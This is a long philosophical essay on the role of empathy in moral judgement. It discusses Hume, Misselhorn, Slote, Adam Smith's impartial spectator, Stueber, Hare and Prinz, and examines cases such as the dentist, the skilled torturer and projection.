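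Hume's answer explains why esteem is steadier than sympathy, but it also reduces the role of perceptual empathy. Someone judging Brutus cannot see the faces of the Romans whom Brutus helped or harmed. He has to work out from a book how Brutus's character affected them. Hume gives a similar account of virtue that misfortune has made useless. A generous man in a dungeon helps nobody, so an observer has no beneficiary's pleasure to share. According to Hume, the observer imagines the trait's usual effects. Sympathy still provides the feeling in such cases, but imagination and knowledge determine whose feelings the judge considers. Adam Smith gave imagination a larger role from the start.

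### Seeing someone as a centre of needs

Misselhorn also argues from perceptual empathy to morality, but her idea of morality comes from Immanuel Kant. Her 2024 chapter adopts his idea that people are ends in themselves and not merely means to the ends of others, without his emphasis on duty and principles or his view that ethics is purely rational. Following the philosopher Kurt Baier, she suggests that taking the moral point of view means regarding people as equally important "centres" of needs, desires and aims. Empathy is a way of seeing one particular individual as such a centre. The moral point of view goes beyond empathy because empathy does not provide the rules of a group or, by itself, show that everyone is equally important.

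She agrees that imagining oneself in another's position is important in moral deliberation. But she thinks perceptual empathy is more fundamental, because a person must already recognise that someone has a perspective before trying to imagine it. Perceptual empathy doesn't depend on this recognition and can produce it. For example, a child who feels a pang when her brother cries may discover that things matter to him too.

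This is a good reason to think that something must come before perspective-taking, but perceptual empathy is not the only candidate. A child could learn that her brother has wants and fears from what people tell her or from how he behaves. The argument also uses "centre" in two senses. To imagine what an opponent will do next, a chess player must recognise that he has aims, but she does not have to see them as important and may hope to frustrate all of them. Perspective-taking therefore presupposes only that the other person has a mind, not that he is an end in himself.

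Misselhorn's condition of other-awareness raises a further difficulty, since it seems to require some recognition that another being has feelings. She could reply that this recognition arises together with the empathic feeling, not before it. That is plausible, but if perceptual empathy involves the recognition from the start, it is less clear that perceptual empathy explains where the recognition comes from.

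### The gauge and the altimeter

Misselhorn's argument also requires that an observer's empathic pain be about the other person's pain. An onlooker who sees a child burn her hand feels something unpleasant, but that alone doesn't make the feeling about the child's pain, since a headache is also unpleasant and isn't about anyone else.

Her explanation draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who holds that a mental state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. Fear, for example, has the function of tracking danger. A state can also acquire a new function, as an instrument can. Because air pressure falls with height, someone can mark a pressure gauge's dial in metres and use it as an altimeter. The same pointer movements then represent altitude as well as pressure. Dretske applies this idea to learning a language, where the learner still hears sounds but the same experiences come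 to represent words too.

Misselhorn thinks something similar happens in empathy. If seeing others in pain reliably produces a matching feeling in the observer, that feeling comes to represent their pain. According to Misselhorn, pain itself represents harm, as fear represents danger. The observer's feeling is therefore about the child's pain, which is about the harm to her hand.

Reliability cannot be the whole explanation, since contagion can be reliable too. Misselhorn therefore distinguishes the recalibrated feeling from the original one by two of her conditions for empathy, asymmetry and other-awareness. The comparison with the gauge helps explain how one state can have two functions. It is less helpful for explaining how a feeling acquires the second function, since nobody marks a new scale on a child's feelings. Misselhorn suggests that social experience may recalibrate them. She also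 notes that her main argument does not depend on Dretske's theory.

### From felt pain to moral judgement

The argument has ten steps. Misselhorn intends each to describe both a cause and a logical connection, so that the sequence explains how moral judgement arises in the mind and also why it makes sense. In paraphrase, they are:

1. Pain feels bad to the person who has it.
2. People who observe signs of someone's pain feel that pain empathically.
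3. This empathic pain feels bad to them too.
4. A bad feeling about something is a negative evaluation of it.
5. Empathic pain is about the other person's pain.
6. So empathic pain is a negative evaluation of the other person's pain.
7. This evaluation is a moral one, or at least a proto-moral one.
8. More general moral judgements develop from it.
9. A negative evaluation of this kind disposes people to do something about its object.
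10. So empathic pain disposes people to do something about the other person's pain.

Steps 1 and 3 rest on what pain is like and on the requirement that an empathic feeling match the original. Step 2 describes a tendency with exceptions, since Misselhorn accepts that mood, similarity and familiarity affect whether people empathise. For step 4, she relies on Bennett Helm's view that feelings involve a sense of whether things are going well or badly. Someone who is afraid of a dog, for example, already takes the dog to be something bad. Step 5 follows from recalibration, and step 6 from the steps before it.

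In step 7, Misselhorn argues that the observer's evaluation is moral because it concerns another individual's well-being rather than his own. The child's pain bothers him for her sake, not because it is a nuisance or a disadvantage to him. Misselhorn calls this kind of concern seeing someone as an end. She offers the word "proto-moral" to readers who think that real moral evaluation requires moral concepts.

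In step 8, a person who has felt such pangs many times notices what the occasions had in common and forms a rule by induction, such as that it is wrong to hurt someone on purpose without good reason. She can then apply the rule to a new case without feeling anything. Misselhorn takes this part of the account from Smith.

Steps 9 and 10 concern motivation. Misselhorn argues that helping is the fitting response to an empathic pang, even though the observer could get rid of it by looking away or leaving. Her reason is that an evaluation functions to change the thing evaluated, not merely to stop the feeling. Fear likewise calls for dealing with the danger rather than taking a sedative. The form of the disposition depends on the observer's role, so someone causing the pain feels an urge to stop, and a bystander feels an urge to help. Misselhorn thinks the urge to stop is stronger and evolutionarily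 older, and she connects it with the psychologist James Blair's hypothesis that signs of distress automatically inhibit violence.

The psychologist Daniel Batson denies that such motivation is moral. In his view, a person acts morally only when promoting a moral principle, and his studies suggest that empathy can lead people to violate their principles. Misselhorn replies with the example of Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery because he feels for him, but he feels guilty about it because he accepts the moral rules of a slave-owning society. It seems clear that Huck does the right thing and that his principles are at fault. The example shows that a motive can be morally good without coming from a principle, and that a feeling can give someone a reason to reconsider a principle, though it doesn't show that empathy is a better guide than principles in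 general.

### Approval as warmth

In Misselhorn's argument, the person judging shares the feelings of the one who suffers, whereas the American philosopher Michael Slote, in *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010), thinks the judge has to empathise with the person who acts. If a nurse feels a patient's fear and sits down to comfort him, an onlooker who notices her concern is warmed by it, and for Slote this warmth is moral approval. If she walks past without interest, her coldness chills the onlooker, and for Slote this chill is disapproval. He calls the onlooker's empathy associative, his counterpart to perceptual empathy.

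Herlinde Pauer-Studer, in *Moral Sentimentalism and the Normativity of Empathy* (2016), points out that empathy has a different source at each of the two levels, since the nurse responds to the patient and the onlooker responds to the nurse. On her reading, this limits moral concern and blame to human agents, because the theory no longer rests directly on pleasure and pain. She also explains how Slote connects judgement with motivation. Someone chilled by other people's indifference will tend to avoid being indifferent himself.

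Slote's theory also differs from Hume's in that the observer responds to the agent's motive, rather than sharing the pleasure or pain that a character trait produces. Frazer, in *Smith contra Slote*, illustrates this with a negligent driver. For Slote, the driver can be criticised for lacking enough concern for others, whether or not he hits anyone. Frazer objects that people react quite differently when such a driver injures someone, and that a theory of moral psychology has to explain this difference even if it is unjustified.

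Slote also uses warmth to explain what moral words refer to. According to *On Moral Sentimentalism* (Roughley and Schramme, 2015), he holds that moral goodness is whatever causes the feeling of warmth towards agents that empathy transmits. The feeling only identifies the property, which is the agent's warm concern. This is meant to make moral judgements objective, because they are about the agent and not the onlooker's reaction. But Slote also thinks that nobody can fully understand a claim about right and wrong without having had such feelings, so he considers empathy necessary for moral judgement.

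He concludes from this account of reference that virtue is caring. In Kauppinen's reconstruction of the argument, virtue is whatever people register through empathy as warmth, and only warm caring can be registered in this way, so virtue must be warm caring. Kauppinen objects that people can act justly from other motives. A judge who dislikes a defendant may still give him a fair trial out of respect for the law, and this seems virtuous even if nobody finds it heart-warming.

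Another problem is that approval does not always feel warm, or disapproval cold. Frazer observes that people can approve coolly of someone who scrupulously keeps minor rules and, following a point by Angela Smith, that deliberate cruelty tends to make people boil with anger. Slote could treat warmth and chill as loose metaphors for feeling drawn to someone and feeling put off, but then it is doubtful that the onlooker's feeling is empathy. A nurse who empathises with a frightened patient feels something like fear, so an onlooker who shared her feeling would be frightened, not pleasantly warmed. An indifferent nurse may feel nothing at all towards the patient, leaving the onlooker no feeling to share.

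Neil Roughley develops a version of this objection in one of the chapters that he and Schramme introduce. He considers several ways in which disapproval might be a form of empathy, including empathy with cold-bloodedness and a failure to empathize with someone's lack of empathy, and rejects them all. He suggests instead that indignation is resentment on the victim's behalf, transferred by empathy. This would fit a theory based on perceptual empathy well, because the onlooker shares a feeling that somebody can actually have. Slote rejects Roughley's versions of disapproval and adds that an agent's warmth draws on the warmth people experience when others nurture them. That may explain why kindness feels warm, but it doesn't explain how one person can catch another's lack of feeling.

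We can also empathise with someone whose action we condemn, and Watson, in *Comments on Michael Slote's moral sentimentalism*, treats this as evidence that moral judgements are not simply feelings of warmth or chill. For example, we might feel deeply for a man who lies in court to protect his brother. Slote could reply that approval responds to the agent's concern for others, not to everything he feels. The man's love for his brother may warm an onlooker while his indifference to the victim of the crime chills her. But she still has to decide how much each should count, and her mixed feelings don't settle that.

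### The dentist

Suppose a dentist has to drill into an infected tooth and the anaesthetic has not worked properly. The patient's daughter sees his face twist with pain and feels bad about it. Everything up to step 6 of Misselhorn's argument applies to her, and according to step 7 her feeling is already a proto-moral evaluation. But the dentist is doing nothing wrong, so if her feeling amounts to a judgement against him, it is a poor starting point for morality.

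The best reply is that the daughter's feeling is about the pain, not the dentist. The feeling is accurate, because her father's pain is bad even when the treatment is worth it, and a painless treatment would be better. Condemnation enters only at step 8, where the rule forbids hurting people "without good reason", and the dentist has a good reason. The disposition in step 10 can also give way to other considerations. Misselhorn mentions emergency surgery without anaesthesia, which onlookers would not try to stop once they understood it was for the patient's benefit.

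This reply saves step 7, but it makes step 8 harder to defend. If a torturer were drilling into the same tooth, the father's face might look the same and the daughter might feel the same pang. Someone who formed moral rules only from such pangs would conclude that causing pain is wrong. To add an exception for good reasons, she would need to know that the infection will spread without treatment or that the patient has consented, and she can't see either in his face. Perceptual empathy would also miss the wrong done by a dentist who drills healthy teeth for money under a perfect anaesthetic, because his patients show no pain.

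Imaginative empathy might supply some of what perceptual empathy lacks. *On Moral Sentimentalism* includes an exchange between Monika Betzler and Slote about a mother who takes an unwilling child to the doctor. Betzler objects that sharing a person's feelings does not reveal what is good for that person, since people can be wrong about their own good. Slote answers that the mother vividly pictures what her child's life could be like without treatment, and that this moves her more than the child's present reluctance does. His answer is plausible, but it depends on the mother's imagination, since no present sign of feeling could show her the child's future.

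Slote's theory can distinguish the dentist from the torturer because the dentist cares about the patient and the torturer does not. But an onlooker still has to detect this difference, and a dentist who cares a great deal may be brusque. If a charming dentist is drilling healthy teeth, Slote can say that the dentist's apparent warmth misleads the onlooker, since he identifies goodness with actual concern. But the onlooker can discover this only by learning what the dentist is doing and why.

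Another doubt about step 7 is whether feeling bad about someone's pain amounts to concern for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the connection between affective empathy and concern as contingent. Some people in caring professions become so used to misery that they suffer from compassion fatigue, and empathic feelings can also overwhelm a person so much that he can no longer care about the one who is suffering. Misselhorn can answer that the overwhelmed person is now in personal distress, so his feeling is no longer about the other's pain. This answer protects step 7, but only by making empathy in her sense rarer than strong reactions to suffering.

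The argument therefore depends largely on what "evaluation" means in step 4. If it means only that something feels bad, step 7 does not follow, since a hotel guest can find groans from the next room unpleasant without caring about the person groaning. If such feelings are ways of caring, as Helm thinks, step 7 follows easily, but then step 4 already assumes much of the concern the argument was supposed to explain. Misselhorn's argument is more convincing as an account of how caring about someone can begin with a feeling, before any rule or reflection, than as a proof that the feeling always includes caring.

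She claims that empathy is one of the roots of the moral point of view and makes people more sensitive to the moral claims of others. Unlike Slote, she states repeatedly that empathy is neither necessary for moral judgement and motivation nor a constitutive part of the moral point of view, and she allows that someone without the capacity for empathy might still reach that point of view. She argues that reason can correct empathy's tendency to favour those who are near and dear, and that empathy can correct people's readiness to find reasons for what they wanted to do anyway.

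## The view that moral judgement needs imaginative empathy

Adam Smith agreed with Hume that moral judgement comes from sharing the feelings of others, but he thought people share those feelings by imagining the others' situation. *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) begins with a man whose brother is on the rack. The man cannot learn through his senses what his brother suffers, because they never carry him beyond his own body. He can get an idea of the pain only by imagining himself undergoing the same torture, and when he does, he trembles.

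Smith uses imagination to explain even reactions that look like resonance. When people see a blow about to land on someone's leg, they draw back their own leg. A crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope twists and balances as he does. Smith thinks they feel what they would have to do in the dancer's place, but a mirroring mechanism could explain both cases equally well.

Smith's example of the angry man is more persuasive. A stranger who sees a furious man doesn't usually become angry with the man's enemy. The stranger doesn't know what provoked the man but can see whom he threatens, and so tends to side with that person. Smith admits that grief and joy sometimes seem to pass instantly from one person to another. Even then, he says, the feeling stays weak until the onlooker knows the cause, and the first thing people ask someone in tears is what has happened.

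In other cases the spectator feels something that the other person does not. A man who has lost his reason may laugh and sing while his visitors are in anguish. People blush for someone who is being rude and doesn't notice. They pity the dead for lying in a cold grave without sunlight, though none of this can trouble the dead, and Smith calls this an illusion of the imagination. Under a strict congruence condition, none of these cases is empathy. They still matter to Smith's theory because they show that imagining a situation produces a feeling suited to it, whether or not the person in the situation has that feeling. A spectator can therefore compare the feeling that suits the situation with the one the person actually has.

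### Approval and blame

Smith holds that approval consists in this comparison. The spectator imagines being in the other person's situation and notices how he responds. If the other person's feeling matches his response, he approves of it as suited to its cause. If a man weeps for a week over a lost umbrella, the spectator cannot share his grief and so disapproves of it. Smith thinks people judge opinions in the same way, since to approve of an argument's conclusion is to be convinced by the argument.

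Brown (2012), in *Intersubjectivity and moral judgment in The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, distinguishes three elements in this account: the other person's original feeling, the spectator's response to the same situation, and the spectator's comparison of the two. Hume objected that approval is always pleasant, whereas sharing a feeling is not. Smith replied in his second edition that the shared feeling may be painful, as with grief, but that noticing the agreement is always pleasant.

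People also approve of feelings they don't share at the time. A busy passer-by who learns that a distressed stranger's father has just died may feel nothing, yet think the grief entirely reasonable. According to Smith, the passer-by knows from experience that he would share the grief if he took the time to picture the stranger's situation. Approval can therefore rest on "conditional sympathy" and on general rules drawn from past cases. This makes the theory more plausible but weakens the claim that moral judgement needs imaginative empathy. People may need it to learn how to judge, but not each time they judge.

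The person in distress uses imagination too. He wants others to share his feelings, but theirs are always weaker, because they never quite forget that the misfortune isn't theirs. He therefore imagines how he looks to them and calms down enough for them to share what he feels. Smith thinks the virtue of self-command develops from this effort, and the virtue of humanity from the spectator's effort to share the sufferer's feelings.

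Blame involves a victim as well as an agent. Smith holds that an action seems to deserve punishment when an impartial bystander can share the victim's resentment of it. The bystander must first consider the agent's motives, because he won't share the resentment if he sympathises with those motives. A murderer on the scaffold may resent the judge who sentenced him. Onlookers may pity the murderer, but they do not share his resentment, since they would have wanted the same sentence. If the victim is dead, people imagine the resentment he would feel if he could. Smith thinks this is why they want murderers punished, even before they consider whether punishment is useful.

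Smith's account fits the case of the dentist better than a theory based on perceptual empathy. The patient's daughter can imagine the dentist's position and go along with his reason for drilling, so she has no resentment to share. She could not go along with a torturer's motive. And if a dentist drills healthy teeth for money under a perfect anaesthetic, she can imagine how the patient would resent it if he knew. In all three cases, however, she must first find out why the person is drilling, which she cannot do by imagination alone.

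### The impartial spectator

Real spectators may be badly informed or friends with one party, so Smith's standard is the response of an impartial spectator, an imagined observer who knows the facts and has no stake in the outcome. This spectator still has ordinary human emotions, including resentment, and so can share the feelings of the people he judges.

The book's third part, *Of the Foundation of our Judgments concerning our own Sentiments and Conduct*, explains how people come to judge themselves by this standard. Someone who grew up alone would never wonder whether his feelings were proper, any more than whether his face was handsome. In society, he sees from others' faces which of his feelings they share, and he starts to look at himself as they do. Eventually he can do this without an audience. Smith says he divides himself into two persons, one who acts and one who judges, and asks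 whether a fair observer could enter into his motives.

Smith thinks people want to deserve praise as well as to receive it, and that a sensible person gets no satisfaction from applause for something he did not do. A man whose crime nobody will ever discover may still be ashamed, because he knows how others would see him if they knew. The impartial spectator corrects self-love. Smith says we learn from this spectator that each of us is only one among many and "in no respect better" than the rest.

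But if people acquire their inner spectator from those around them, that spectator may also share their prejudices. Someone who grows up among slave-owners may imagine an observer who knows all the facts, has no money in slavery, and still sees nothing wrong with it. Smith can reply that such an observer has not really entered into the position of the slaves. This is a good reply, but it works only if the standard already includes the idea that everyone counts equally.

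### Why anyone should care what the spectator thinks

Stueber (2015), in *Naturalism and the Normative Domain*, argues that Hume was right about the importance of empathy for morality but wrong about how it works. On Hume's account, an observer infers what someone feels, and the idea of that feeling then turns into the feeling itself. Stueber objects that this doesn't explain why empathy is biased. If the observer has the idea of grief and has felt grief before, it shouldn't matter whether the griever is next door or far away. It also shouldn't matter whether he reads about a misfortune in a dull historian or a gifted one, yet Hume says it does. Hume could answer, in line with his theory, that nearness and good writing give the idea the extra liveliness it needs. Stueber's objection that Hume's mechanism cannot explain emotional contagion in infants is harder to answer.

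Stueber's main argument, however, is about blame. A baseball fan who criticises a football player for breaking the rules of baseball gives the player no reason to play differently, since he never accepted those rules. Moral blame is supposed to be different, because anyone who tells a thief that stealing is wrong appeals to a standard that the thief should recognise simply as a human agent. If blame only made him feel a chill, as it does on Slote's theory, his only reason to listen would be that he wants to get on with his neighbours. Morality would be what Stueber calls "a glorified form of peer pressure". Yet people who condemn slavery don't think it would become acceptable if its supporters formed their own community.

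Stueber thinks Smith only partly answers this. A desire to be praiseworthy may explain why people do care about the impartial spectator, but not why they should. Stueber's own answer starts with everyday life, where he thinks people understand each other's reasons by putting themselves in the other person's position. Being told "I just don't get why you did that" threatens a person's view of himself as a rational agent. He may reply that the critic has misunderstood him and overlooked something important about his situation. According to Stueber, he is then appealing to a fairer observer, and so commits himself to that observer's standard.

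The same commitment appears when perspectives conflict. A father who imagines himself in his teenage daughter's position may find that her friends' opinion seems all-important, though it seems silly from his own point of view. He now has both perspectives in mind and has to ask which assumptions are more reasonable. Stueber thinks this question makes sense only from a standpoint that favours neither perspective. On his account, a reason is good if every impartial spectator could re-enact it as a reason for acting, and discussion about which reasons pass this test may never end.

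This explains well why people argue about their reasons instead of merely exchanging feelings, but it is less clear that it commits everyone to morality. A swindler wants his victims to misunderstand him, and he may not mind if they later find him incomprehensible. He might also justify himself only to other swindlers, who understand him. Stueber can reply that even the swindler implicitly claims to have good reasons. But good reasons needn't be moral ones, and Stueber himself describes the impartial spectator's perspective as that of practical reason in general, from which people also judge traits such as thrift and punctuality. He leaves open whether a theory based on feelings can explain what makes a perspective impartial.

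### What a psychopath might not know

An amoral person may know which acts other people call wrong. Deigh (1995) asks in *Empathy and universalizability* whether someone could know right from wrong, and be able to control his conduct, yet remain unmoved by this knowledge. Psychopaths seem to be such people, but they aren't a real example if they lack some part of moral knowledge.

Deigh considers two things that psychopaths might lack. The first is consistency, in the sense of Kant's test that a person must be able to will that everyone act on his principle. A man who takes his neighbour's money but is outraged when someone takes his own seems to fail this test. Deigh rejects this explanation. One reason to doubt it is that a ruthless person can be consistent if he thinks everyone may take what they can get and regards his own losses as bad luck.

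The other candidate is empathy. Moral knowledge would require mature empathy, in which a person takes up another's perspective and sees why her aims matter to her. Catching others' feelings, as infants do, would not be enough. Without mature empathy, someone could know that stealing is wrong only as a tourist knows which side of the road the locals drive on. He could state the rule and predict what happens to people who break it, but he would not understand that the reason for it is what theft does to the victim.

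After reviewing research in developmental psychology, Deigh concludes that this possibility "remains open". This is a weaker claim than that psychopaths lack moral knowledge because they lack empathy. The proposal also needs a precise account of what mature empathy adds. A psychopath may be able to see why someone's savings matter to her, if that only means knowing what she would lose and how she would feel. He may be unable to recognise that her savings give *him* a reason not to take them, but if mature empathy includes this recognition, it already includes the moral response it was meant to explain.

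### The bicycle and the car

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought that consistency and imagination together are enough to settle moral questions. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he discusses a driver who wants to park where someone has left a bicycle. The driver could move it, but its owner would rather he didn't. Suppose the driver's preference for moving it has a strength of 6 and the cyclist's preference for leaving it has a strength of 2. (Hare's argument doesn't depend on particular numbers.)

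For Hare, someone who says that a person ought to do something prescribes it for every situation of exactly the same kind, whoever holds each position. If the driver says he ought to move the bicycle, he must also accept that someone should move it in an imaginary case where he is the cyclist and has her preferences.

The driver now has to find out what he wants for that case. Hare distinguishes a prediction, "If I were the cyclist, I would want the bicycle left alone", from a preference that the driver has now, "I want the bicycle left alone if I am ever in the cyclist's position". Hare claims that the driver cannot fully know that the prediction is true without having the preference, and having it as strongly as the cyclist has hers. Imagining the cyclist as himself already involves caring what happens to her, because people care about whoever they think of as "me".

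The driver therefore has both preferences and can weigh them as he would two wishes of his own. In the table, a satisfied preference counts as positive and a frustrated one as negative.

| | In the driver's position | In the cyclist's position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the bicycle | +6 | −2 | +4 |
| Leave it | −6 | +2 | −4 |

He should move it. If the cyclist's preference has a strength of 9, perhaps because she needs to find the bicycle quickly to visit someone in hospital, the totals are −3 for moving it and +3 for leaving it, so he should leave it. The totals are the same if three bicycles are in the way and each owner has a preference of strength 3. Hare concludes that moral reasoning leads to a form of utilitarianism, in which the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, taken together.

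The claim about equal preferences is the most doubtful step. A man who has given up drinking knows that after one glass he would badly want another. He can imagine the craving vividly, since he remembers it, and still want his friends to refuse him. So he can imagine a preference fully without now wanting anyone to satisfy it. Hare deals with such cases by adding a requirement of prudence, under which people must give their future preferences the weight they will have at the time. But this rule about what to want does not follow from imagining the craving accurately.

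It is also unclear why the driver needs imagination to do the sum. If a reliable witness told him that the cyclist's preference has a strength of 2, he could fill in the table without putting himself in her place. Hare would say that the driver doesn't really know what the number stands for until he imagines having the preference himself. That may be true, but then the driver needs imagination to care about the number, not to work out the answer.

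### The skilled torturer

A torturer may be very good at imagining what a prisoner fears most. A swindler may picture exactly how a lonely widow will feel when she reads his letter, and choose his words accordingly. Both use perspective-taking to do harm, so it seems a person can be expert at it without having any moral sense.

The simplest reply is that imaginative empathy may be necessary for moral judgement without being sufficient. A surgeon needs to know anatomy, even though that knowledge doesn't make someone a good doctor and murderers can use it too. This reply is correct, but it limits what imagination can explain. If the torturer and a decent person imagine the prisoner's fear equally well, something else must make the moral difference between them.

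Smith would probably deny that they imagine it equally well. He thinks that anyone who really puts himself in the prisoner's place feels some of the prisoner's distress, and that even the greatest ruffian is not entirely without such feelings. The torturer may only be working out what the prisoner will feel, as a mechanic works out where an engine will fail. Bailey makes a related point about fear of spiders in *Empathy with vicious perspectives?*. Someone can suppose that a spider is menacing without feeling any emotion, but this is very different from picturing it as menacing, the way a frightened person does.

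This reply works for a cold torturer but not for a sadist, who may want to feel some of the prisoner's terror because it excites him. Smith's better answer is that judging requires more than imagining the victim. The sadist would also have to consider whether an impartial spectator could go along with his motive, and whether that spectator would share the prisoner's resentment. He may have the imagination to do this but never use it that way. In that case, his fault is that he fails to look at himself impartially, rather than that he fails to empathize with the prisoner.

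Hare's theory leads to a similar result. If the swindler fully represents the widow's wish to keep her savings, he acquires an equally strong wish that he should keep the savings if he is ever in her position. This wish conflicts with his plan only if he asks what he *ought* to do, because the answer must prescribe the same act for both positions. Hare accepts that a person can avoid this conflict by making no moral judgements. So on his view, too, imagination makes someone moral only if he is already willing to treat the other person's position as equal to his own. Misselhorn thinks perceptual empathy first makes people see others in this way, but a sadist excited by a prisoner's face is a difficult case for her as well.

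### Projection

People who try to imagine another's situation may only find out how they themselves would feel in it. Suppose a surgeon imagines being deaf. He thinks of losing music and his children's voices, so he pities a patient who was born deaf and is content. He has imagined a loss that she never suffered. Experiments are needed to find out how often people make such mistakes, but even rare ones raise a problem for the theory.

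Some of Smith's examples work the same way. The visitor who pities the cheerful madman imagines being in the madman's condition while keeping his own present reason, which Smith says may be impossible. But elsewhere, in a passage Stueber quotes, Smith says that when he condoles with a man who has lost his only son, he imagines being that man, and changes not only circumstances but "persons and characters".

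Neither version is satisfactory alone. If the surgeon keeps his own character, he judges the patient by feelings she doesn't have. If he gives it up completely, he feels whatever she feels and can no longer disapprove of anything. The father who imagines being his teenage daughter will find nothing silly in her behaviour. According to Brown, the philosopher Robert Gordon argues that Smith needs both procedures and fails to distinguish them. The spectator has to imagine *being* the other person to find out what she feels, and then imagine being *himself* in her situation to have an independent response to compare with hers.

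Gordon's suggestion removes the contradiction, but the surgeon would still make the wrong judgement unless he corrected his own independent response for what he knows about people born deaf. In Stueber's example, someone has stolen a rich man's car. An observer with one car should consider what one car means to a person with twenty, not just how he would feel if his own disappeared. Bailey doubts that the two kinds of imagining are always distinct, since it is often unclear how much of oneself one has left out. That seems right, and it suggests that people move between them, correcting as they go.

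Heidi Maibom concludes in *The Space Between* (2022) that we should correct empathy's biases with more empathy, from several perspectives, rather than rely on an impartial spectator. She argues that the person who acts sees a situation differently from someone who observes it, and that a good judge has to combine both views. She thinks the impartial spectator ignores what is individual about each perspective, leaves no room for special obligations to friends and family, and encourages paternalism.

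In *Three cheers for More Empathy with Some Additional Sympathy for Adam Smith's Impartial Spectator*, Stueber defends Smith against all three charges. He compares the impartial spectator to a football fan watching two teams he doesn't support. The fan knows the emotions of the game from his own experience and can put himself in any player's position, but he doesn't care who wins. Such a spectator can recognise that parents owe more to their own children than to others, as long as he applies this to all parents, and he would still object to nepotism.

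Maibom replies that morality isn't a game, and that people whose lives a judgement may ruin deserve a judge who is involved rather than one with no stake in the result. She also doubts that anyone could know all the relevant facts from a single point of view. Her hardest question is how a person can tell whether he has taken up the perspective of "any one of us" or only his own. The surgeon may sincerely believe that anyone would want to be able to hear, and so press an operation on a patient who doesn't want it.

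The disagreement seems smaller than it first appears. The perspectives Maibom wants to combine can conflict. The judge then has to decide which should take priority, and it would be unfair to base that decision on his own interests, so some commitment to impartiality is hard to avoid. Maibom is right, though, that a judge cannot check his impartiality just by imagining more carefully, because the same prejudice may affect every attempt. The surgeon's best check is to ask the patient. This fits Stueber's 2015 account, in which people work out an impartial view through conversation and can always challenge it.

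### Understanding and excusing

If understanding people means sharing their feelings, understanding them may make us too lenient. A juror who imagines a violent man's childhood, humiliations and rage may end up thinking that anyone would have done the same. Smith seems especially open to this objection, because he says that to sympathise entirely with a feeling is to approve of it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall reads him similarly. Brown explains that, for Darwall, when we try to share someone's feeling we are also working out what to feel in that person's place, so failing to share it already expresses the view that it is unwarranted.

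Stueber answers that people can understand a perspective without adopting it, by keeping the beliefs and values they borrow separate from their own. He mentions Indian film comedies in which a mother understands very well why her daughter doesn't want an arranged marriage. The mother once loved someone else too, but she gave him up, learned to love her husband and now believes in the custom. Through empathy, she sees that her daughter's reluctance is reasonable from the daughter's point of view, but she doesn't approve of it. Stueber concludes that perspective-taking is necessary for approval, but is only a first step when someone breaks an established norm.

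Bailey likewise distinguishes finding an emotion intelligible from thinking it correct, but she describes a conflict that this distinction does not entirely remove. On one influential view of virtue, a fully good person doesn't feel the attraction of doing wrong. Such a person could not empathise with an employee tempted to keep quiet about a manufacturing fault to save his job. But people often need others to understand their less admirable feelings, and part of being good is meeting such needs. The employee would get little comfort from being told that someone can see why he values his job, but not how keeping it could tempt him in these circumstances. Bailey considers the solution that a good person has several emotional outlooks available and acts on only one, though such a person may seem divided against herself.

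The mother in the comedies shows that approval cannot simply be a matter of sharing a feeling. She understands her daughter as well as anyone could, but her belief in the custom decides her verdict. Smith would say that she hasn't asked whether an impartial spectator would share the daughter's feeling. But if spectators from different cultures would answer differently, she cannot work out which of them is right through empathy alone.

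Smith has a better answer for the juror. Smith requires him to imagine not only the violent man's life but also himself in the victim's position, and to ask whether he shares the victim's resentment. He may pity the attacker and still resent the attack, as the onlookers at the scaffold pity the murderer without wishing to release him.

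## The view that moral judgement rests on neither

Some philosophers think the juror should judge the attack without sharing anyone's feelings. They include both rationalists, who trace moral judgement to reason, and sentimentalists, who trace it to emotion. The debate between the two camps is old, but according to Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, it has revived in recent decades, partly because psychologists and neuroscientists now study moral judgement. A rationalist can easily do without empathy, but one of empathy's most thorough critics, the philosopher Jesse Prinz, is a sentimentalist. He thinks that moral judgements consist of emotions but don't come from empathy.

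*Against Empathy* (Prinz, 2011) defines empathy as feeling an emotion that one takes another person to have. This excludes contagion, because the observer must ascribe the feeling to someone else. Like Hume, Prinz allows empathy to start from signs of an emotion or from its known causes, whether seen or imagined. He therefore argues mainly against perceptual empathy, though some of his arguments also apply to imaginative empathy.

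He denies that people need empathy to make moral judgements, to become capable of making them, or to act on them. These three claims are independent. For example, a woman may have needed empathy as a child to learn that stealing is wrong, but need none today to condemn a thief.

### Judging without empathy

Prinz thinks that approval and disapproval are not themselves empathic feelings, because what an onlooker feels can differ from what the people involved feel. If someone helps a stranger, the stranger feels grateful and the helper perhaps feels pity, but an onlooker who approves feels admiration. If someone robs the stranger, the stranger may feel vulnerable, while the onlooker is angry with the robber. The stranger may be angry too, but the victim of a pickpocket may not have noticed the theft. Even when an onlooker does catch the victim's anger, that anger is already a form of disapproval,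 which the victim must have reached in some other way.

This is a good argument against Hume and Slote. It is weaker against Smith, who can agree that the victim's resentment comes first and still hold that bystanders disapprove by sharing it.

Perhaps empathy isn't part of the judgement but always causes it. Prinz answers with counterexamples:

- A man whose wallet someone has stolen is outraged on his own behalf, and it makes little sense to say that he empathises with himself.
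- Many people condemn consensual incest between adult siblings, although nobody in the story suffers.
- Tax evasion has victims, but they are too scattered to come to mind.
- A reader can denounce the emperor Nero without thinking of anyone he harmed.

Prinz thinks that in each case it is enough to recognise the kind of act. Someone who classifies an act as stealing is already angry about it, because people learn to despise stealing itself. He also raises a case in which empathy seems to favour the wrong answer. A surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. Most people condemn the killing, even though there are five patients to empathise with and only one victim.

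Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, defends empathy with a two-stage model that, like Misselhorn's argument, draws on Smith's account of general rules. People empathise with the victims in a few simple cases, then apply the resulting rules to other cases, including tax evasion. The man whose wallet was stolen disapproves morally, and not just personally, if he would also condemn the same theft from a stranger. In the surgeon's case, Kauppinen thinks judgement depends on whose resentment an observer shares, not on the amount of pain. People resent being used for someone else's benefit more than they resent not being rescued at another's expense. His theory covers only what people owe to each other, so he does not try to explain why people condemn harmless acts.

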